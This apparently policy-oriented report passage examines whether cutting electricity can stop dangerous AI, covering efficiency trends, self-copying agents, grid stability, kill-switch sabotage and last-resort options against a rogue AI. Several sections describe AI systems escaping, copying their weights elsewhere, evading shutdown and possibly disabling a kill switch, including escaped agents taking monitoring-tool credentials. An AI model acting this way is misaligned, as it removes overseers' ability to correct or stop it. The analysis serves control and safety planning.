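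Governments would have considerable control over the satellites before launch. In the United States, a company needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and permission from the FCC to use radio frequencies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, which is a broader duty than most countries have over data centres on the ground. After launch, officials could not cut off the satellites' power, because it would come from the Sun. They would have to order the operator to switch the satellites off, or close the ground stations to cut the computers off from their users.

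### The same result with less power

Efficiency is a more immediate problem for these controls than orbit. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing, and each generation of chips does more computing per watt. If training takes the same length of time, the power needed for a fixed result falls as follows:

*power after t years* = *starting power* / (*algorithmic gain* × *chip gain*)*ᵗ*

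Suppose the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, and chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. The power needed then falls 4.8-fold a year, so a result that takes 100 MW today would take about 0.9 MW in three years. A site of that size would be hard to tell from a hotel in overhead images.

But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 5 months is a 5.3-fold annual gain, and halving every 14 months is a 1.8-fold gain. The table shows the effect of this range, with the chip gain held at 1.6.

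| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined gain per year | Power after three years | Time for 100 MW to fall to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 4.2 MW | 26 months |
| 3-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.9 MW | 18 months |
| 5.3-fold | 8.5-fold | 0.16 MW | 13 months |

The results for three years differ by a factor of about 25, but even the highest is below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The calculation assumes that the site always has the newest chips. A group that hid its chips before an agreement began would benefit only from better algorithms. If those improved three-fold a year, the power it needed would fall from 100 MW to 3.7 MW in three years. Some algorithmic improvements may help large training runs more than small ones. But if a developer publishes the weights of a finished model, nobody else has to train it.

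The newest systems need more and more power because developers use efficiency savings to train more capable models. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single site doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Chip efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, so power use at the largest site grows about two-fold a year. Amazon is planning a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant for one campus in West Texas, more than seven times the load of the largest site operating today. Frontier developers will therefore remain easy to find and will need permits, fuel and equipment on a very large scale.

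Control over power can therefore delay the spread of a new capability but not prevent it. On the middle estimate, officials would have about a year and a half before a result that first took 100 MW could be reproduced at a 10 MW site. They could use that time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for misuse, provided they knew early what the new model could do.

If AI moved to smaller sites, tracking chips would work better than searching for the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a tracked chip stays tracked however small the cluster it joins, although enforcement costs more as more people become able to break the rules. If the computing needed for a violation fell far enough, someone might build a secret factory for simpler chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

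### Systems that copy themselves

An AI system that copied itself to other machines would be the hardest kind to stop by cutting power. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the separate steps involved in self-copying. The models it tested could rent cloud servers, write self-spreading programs, and extract model weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute did not yet consider them a credible threat. Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Colgan and colleagues wrote that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, though they offered this as a caveat to their analysis, not as a test result.

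An agent consists of a model and a fairly small program that sends the model instructions and carries out its replies. Almost any computer can run a copy of the program, but if the copies still rely on the developer's servers for the model, shutting down those servers stops them all. An agent that also copies the model's weights to other computers no longer needs the developer.

Officials would then have to find and stop every copy, since any remaining copy could make more. If there were 20 copies at different sites and officials had an independent 90% chance of stopping each one in time, they would stop all 20 only about 12% of the time. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that software engineers already design important systems to survive the loss of power at one location. A rogue system might already have this protection, and people might copy it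 for their own reasons.

The main counter-argument is that capable models need hardware that few people own. A trillion-parameter model that takes up one terabyte needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, that means two eight-chip servers drawing up to 20 kW. An agent could spread the model over thousands of home computers, but the limited bandwidth and delays between them would make it run very slowly. A thousand full-speed copies would need 16,000 chips and about 20 MW, and the owners of that many chips would probably notice someone else using them.

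This would limit an escaped system's growth more than its survival. Two servers use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, and no utility would notice them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $1,150 a day, which an agent already extorting money could afford. One copy of a model can also serve many agents at once. Cloud companies can find and cut off such a system more easily than utilities can, because they can check who is renting their servers and close a single account.

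The hardware requirement is also shrinking. It is far from certain that running a model will become more efficient as quickly as training one does in the middle estimate. If it did, a system that needs 20 kW today would need about 4 kW in a year and less than 1 kW in two years, which a desktop workstation can draw.

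## What harm could a power shutdown do?

An escaped AI system that needs only one or two servers may be running in a building with thousands of others. Cutting the building's power would also stop any hospital, bank or public service that relies on those servers, and would take a large load off the grid without warning. Hackers or governments could misuse the equipment that makes a fast shutdown possible, and rival states could attack the power supply directly.

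### Lost services

The best example of a complete power cut at a large cloud data centre followed a drone attack on March 1, 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes. Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another strike damaged a third site in Bahrain. One of the Emirati sites caught fire, and firefighters shut off power to the building and its generators, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media. An official trying to stop an AI system there would also have had to shut off the generators as well as the main supply.

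AWS divides its Emirati operation into three availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep a service running if one zone fails. Iranian drone strikes took two of the three offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attack disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Fortune (2026) describes the effects as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software faults that caused outages worldwide. A power cut at one or two sites would therefore probably do serious local harm without taking a whole cloud company offline.

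Customers can protect themselves by paying for spare capacity. If a service spreads its work evenly across several zones, the capacity it needs is:

*total capacity* = *normal capacity* × *zones* / (*zones* − *zones lost*)

A service spread across three zones needs 1.5 times its normal capacity to survive the loss of one zone, and three times to survive the loss of two. Even three times the capacity would not keep it running if officials shut down all three zones because a dangerous model was running in each.

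Officials could do less damage if they knew beforehand who used each building. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* urged grid planners to find out what each computing site is for, including the percentages used for conventional computing, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining. It also recommended reviewing a site again if its owner converts it to a very different use, such as from mining to AI training. These actions are not mandatory, though, and a percentage for conventional computing would not show whether any of it belongs to a hospital.

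Separating AI work from other work in advance is easiest at a training campus with a single tenant. In a shared building, the operator could put a customer's AI servers in a separate hall with its own breakers and batteries, so that staff could cut their power without affecting anyone else. Cloud companies would find this harder because their software moves jobs to whichever servers are free. They would have to reserve some racks for AI, and those racks would sometimes sit idle.

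Physical separation does not protect a service that depends on the AI model itself. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent scans, shutting down the model stops the sorting, even if the hospital's other computers are elsewhere. The hospital then needs a different model or staff who can still sort the scans by hand.

### Why the grid might struggle

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. When a large customer disconnects, the power stations briefly produce more than the remaining customers use. The extra energy speeds up their spinning generators, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. A simple formula gives the initial rate:

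*rise in Hz per second* = 60 × *lost load* / (2 × *energy stored in spinning machines*)

Suppose the machines on a medium-sized grid store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. Losing one gigawatt of demand would raise the frequency by 0.2 Hz in the first second if nothing responded. In practice, automatic controls soon start to reduce the power stations' output. But if the frequency rises too far, some power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid can go from having too much power to too little.

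A sudden loss of load also raises voltage. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, so grid operators use equipment to raise it. When the load disconnects, the lines lose less voltage, but the equipment is still raising it. In the July 2026 event in Virginia, the higher voltage caused a second group of data centres to disconnect.

The grid withstood that event, which involved about 3,800 MW, roughly three times what New Carlisle would draw at its peak. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, according to PJM. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. A large, healthy grid can therefore probably survive the sudden loss of a single one-gigawatt campus.

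Texas has less margin because its main grid is smaller and has only weak links to neighbouring grids. ERCOT, the grid operator, says in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that its studies found a risk of cascading outages if more than 3,200 MW of computing load in one area could disconnect when voltage drops. An order to shut down every large AI site in an area at once could remove a similar amount of load.

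A shutdown may also stop more sites than officials cut off. *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (NERC, 2026) describes a newly identified problem with computing jobs that several data centres share. If a fault interrupts the job at one site, power demand can fall at all of them, even where the grid is working normally. Cutting power to one campus in a multi-site training run might trigger this effect, though NERC says it is not well documented.

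### Shutting down in stages

Grid operators usually want large customers to change their demand gradually. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), a proposal from California's main grid operator and several utilities, would limit changes to an average of 20 MW a minute over any ten minutes. The limit would cover planned shutdowns but not automatic responses to faults. At 20 MW a minute, a 1,000 MW site would take 50 minutes to shut down. Limits elsewhere range from 10 MW a minute in Alberta, where the same shutdown would take 100 minutes, to 30 MW a minute at one American transmission company, where it would take about 33 minutes.

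If an agent is breaking into hospitals, officials need not leave it running for the full fifty minutes while demand falls. They could disconnect the site's network first, then cut power to the halls where the agent is running, and leave unrelated halls until last. Under a limit on the average rate of change, like California's, an operator could in principle switch off 200 MW at once and wait ten minutes before switching off the next 200 MW, although CAISO is also working on limits for faster changes.

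A battery would let the operator stop all the chips at once by absorbing the power they no longer used while the site's demand on the grid fell steadily to zero. If a 1,000 MW site reduced its demand over 50 minutes, the battery would absorb an average of 500 MW, or about 417 megawatt-hours in total. The batteries planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, would hold more than that, but the battery would need to be nearly empty at the start and able to charge at 1,000 MW. Large banks of resistors, which turn electricity into heat, could absorb the power instead.

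The grid operator would also need to prepare. NERC recommends planning for the most severe sudden loss of demand, much as operators already plan for losing a large power station. It also wants operators to agree with large sites on how to reconnect, because if power stations have been switched off, there may not be enough generation when the computers return. In its May alert, NERC asks operators to set up channels for sending instructions to computing sites in an emergency, which could also be used in an AI shutdown.

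Texas has gone further by adopting binding rules. New computing sites must stay connected through specified disturbances and return to at least 90% of their previous demand within two seconds after a typical voltage dip, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The rules took effect on August 1, 2026, but exempt sites already operating by mid-November 2025 and some whose development was well advanced. If a site fails to comply and poses an imminent risk to the grid, ERCOT can order it to disconnect and stay off until it proves the problem is fixed. Like the powers in Senate Bill 6, this one exists only to protect the grid. Industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority to regulate them.

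National rules will take longer. PJM says the first mandatory NERC standards for computing sites, due by the end of 2026, will not cover how sites must behave during disturbances. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by March 31, 2027, and one of its draft papers recommends the Texas rules as a baseline, according to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026). A law on AI shutdowns would need to fit these standards, for example by exempting a site that disconnects because officials told it to.

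### When the shutdown system is the target

A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed that equipment whose only purpose is to stop a dangerous process can be compromised. The attackers had broken into the plant's network and reached a workstation that engineers used to program its safety controllers, which shut down the plant if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Their software, now known as TRITON, could rewrite the controllers' instructions, which might have stopped them from acting in an emergency.

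The attack was discovered because it went wrong. Some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, as they should when they can no longer verify their own state. This happened twice before investigators found the malware. In 2022 the US Justice Department revealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

An AI kill switch could fail in the same two ways. A hacker might trigger it and shut down a data centre that was working normally, or secretly disable it so that it didn't work when officials needed it. An AI system might also try to disable the switch, since OpenAI's escaped agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

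Each Triconex controller at the Saudi plant had a physical key switch, and staff had left it in the position that allowed programming. With the key turned to "run", the attackers should have been unable to load their code from the network. A similar lock on a data centre's breakers would force an intruder to enter the building.

Ukraine provides a second example of why manual controls matter. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that carried remote commands, so the companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within hours. If the breakers had worked only by remote control, restoring power would have taken much longer.

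Manual controls work only if someone on site is willing to act, while a remote switch can shut down a site in seconds even if it is unstaffed or its operator refuses. The best compromise is probably to send the order electronically but have staff confirm it through a separate channel and open the breakers themselves. That might add ten minutes, which would have mattered little in July, when OpenAI was slow to respond, but could matter a lot against an agent copying itself to other sites.

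Requiring several people to agree can reduce mistakes, but the rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose each of three officials has a 1% chance of ordering a shutdown when there is no emergency, and a 1% chance of failing to order one when there is. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Who must give the order | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
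| One official alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two officials | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two officials | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Any two of three officials | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

The last rule does well on both counts, and safety engineers use it for the same reason, but it depends on the voters being independent. The three processors in the Triconex controllers voted on each decision but all ran the same program, so an attacker who rewrote it controlled every vote. Three officials reading the same falsified logs would be no better protected.

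Political misuse is harder to prevent because the person giving the order may have the authority to give it. Governments have already switched off communications to protect themselves. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government made internet providers disconnect most of the country for about five days. A government with a tested way to shut down data centres could use it to cut off a newspaper, a messaging service or an opposition party, and claim that it was stopping a dangerous AI system. The public would often be unable to check that claim because the evidence would be secret or too technical.

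In a country where officials mostly follow the law, a ready-made switch and a vague definition of an emergency would make abuse quicker and easier to excuse. Supporters can rightly reply that a determined autocrat, who can already send police to the building, does not need an AI law. Reports to Parliament and court hearings after the event, such as those in the British proposals, would expose some abuses but not prevent the first one. Limiting an order to named models or data halls would reduce what a dishonest minister could shut down.

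### Sabotage between states

Governments might also cut the power to another country's AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should risk a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

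The paper describes a series of escalating attacks a state could make, with those on power and cooling partway through. The state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as hacking to spoil a training run. It could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, and after that bomb the data centre. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Attacking the power supply could shut down a data centre without destroying its chips, but the same power plant may also supply a city. The paper therefore favours building large data centres far from where people live.

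The first difficulty is knowing when to act. A rival state can see a gigawatt campus in satellite images, but not whether the model inside is close to superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear launch, a training run that crosses a dangerous threshold may look like any other. If the state acts on suspicion, it may attack an ordinary commercial project, but by the time it has proof it may be too late.

Escalation is a more serious problem because MAIM requires a state to strike first. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate if attacked, so each side can wait. A state that expects sabotage may respond by hiding its projects, defending them with weapons or hurrying to finish them. It might also treat an attack on its power plants as the start of a war, whatever reason the attacker gives.

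Dispersal weakens the threat further, because a developer with a second large site can resume training there. Sabotage would therefore only delay a rival, perhaps for a long time if it destroyed large transformers that take years to replace, and it would have to continue for as long as the rival kept trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that stabilising measures are needed to turn that temptation into deterrence. This argument supports planning against such attacks more than it supports relying on them to keep the peace.

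The drone strikes on AWS data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged buildings, interrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting. On March 2, two of the Emirati zones had no power (bne IntelliNews, *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). More drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operation later that month (W.Media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026).

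But they are weak evidence for MAIM. Iran was retaliating in an ongoing war, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a superintelligence project. The sites were commercial cloud facilities, and a frontier training campus in the middle of the United States would be much harder for a foreign drone to reach.

### Options of last resort

If a rogue AI had spread around the world, cutting power to individual sites would no longer be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three more extreme responses that one country might in principle carry out quickly by itself. He found none of them reliable, and all could do enormous damage.

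The most destructive way to cut power is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and cause surges in long power lines. In 1962 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. An explosion at that height has a line of sight to only about 3% of the Earth's surface, and the pulse weakens towards the edge of that area. Reaching computers on every continent would therefore take many detonations, and another nuclear power might mistake any of them for an attack. Shielded computers could survive, while hospitals and water systems across whole regions might lose power for months.

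Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage than shutting down the power, but it would cut off payments, emergency communications and the people trying to coordinate the response. Officials could try to disrupt the protocols that pass traffic between networks, though the number of cables and the internet's built-in redundancy may make a complete shutdown practically impossible, according to 112.ua's account of the study. Even a complete shutdown would only isolate the copies of the AI, which could keep running wherever they had chips and electricity and start spreading again when the connections returned.

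The third option is to release another AI, built only to find the rogue system and either destroy it or take over the computers it needs. This might cause less damage than the other two options, but someone would have to build and test it before the emergency. It would need to spread quickly, resist removal and outwit a capable opponent. Those abilities also make a rogue AI hard to stop, so if its makers lost control of it, they would face a second rogue AI.
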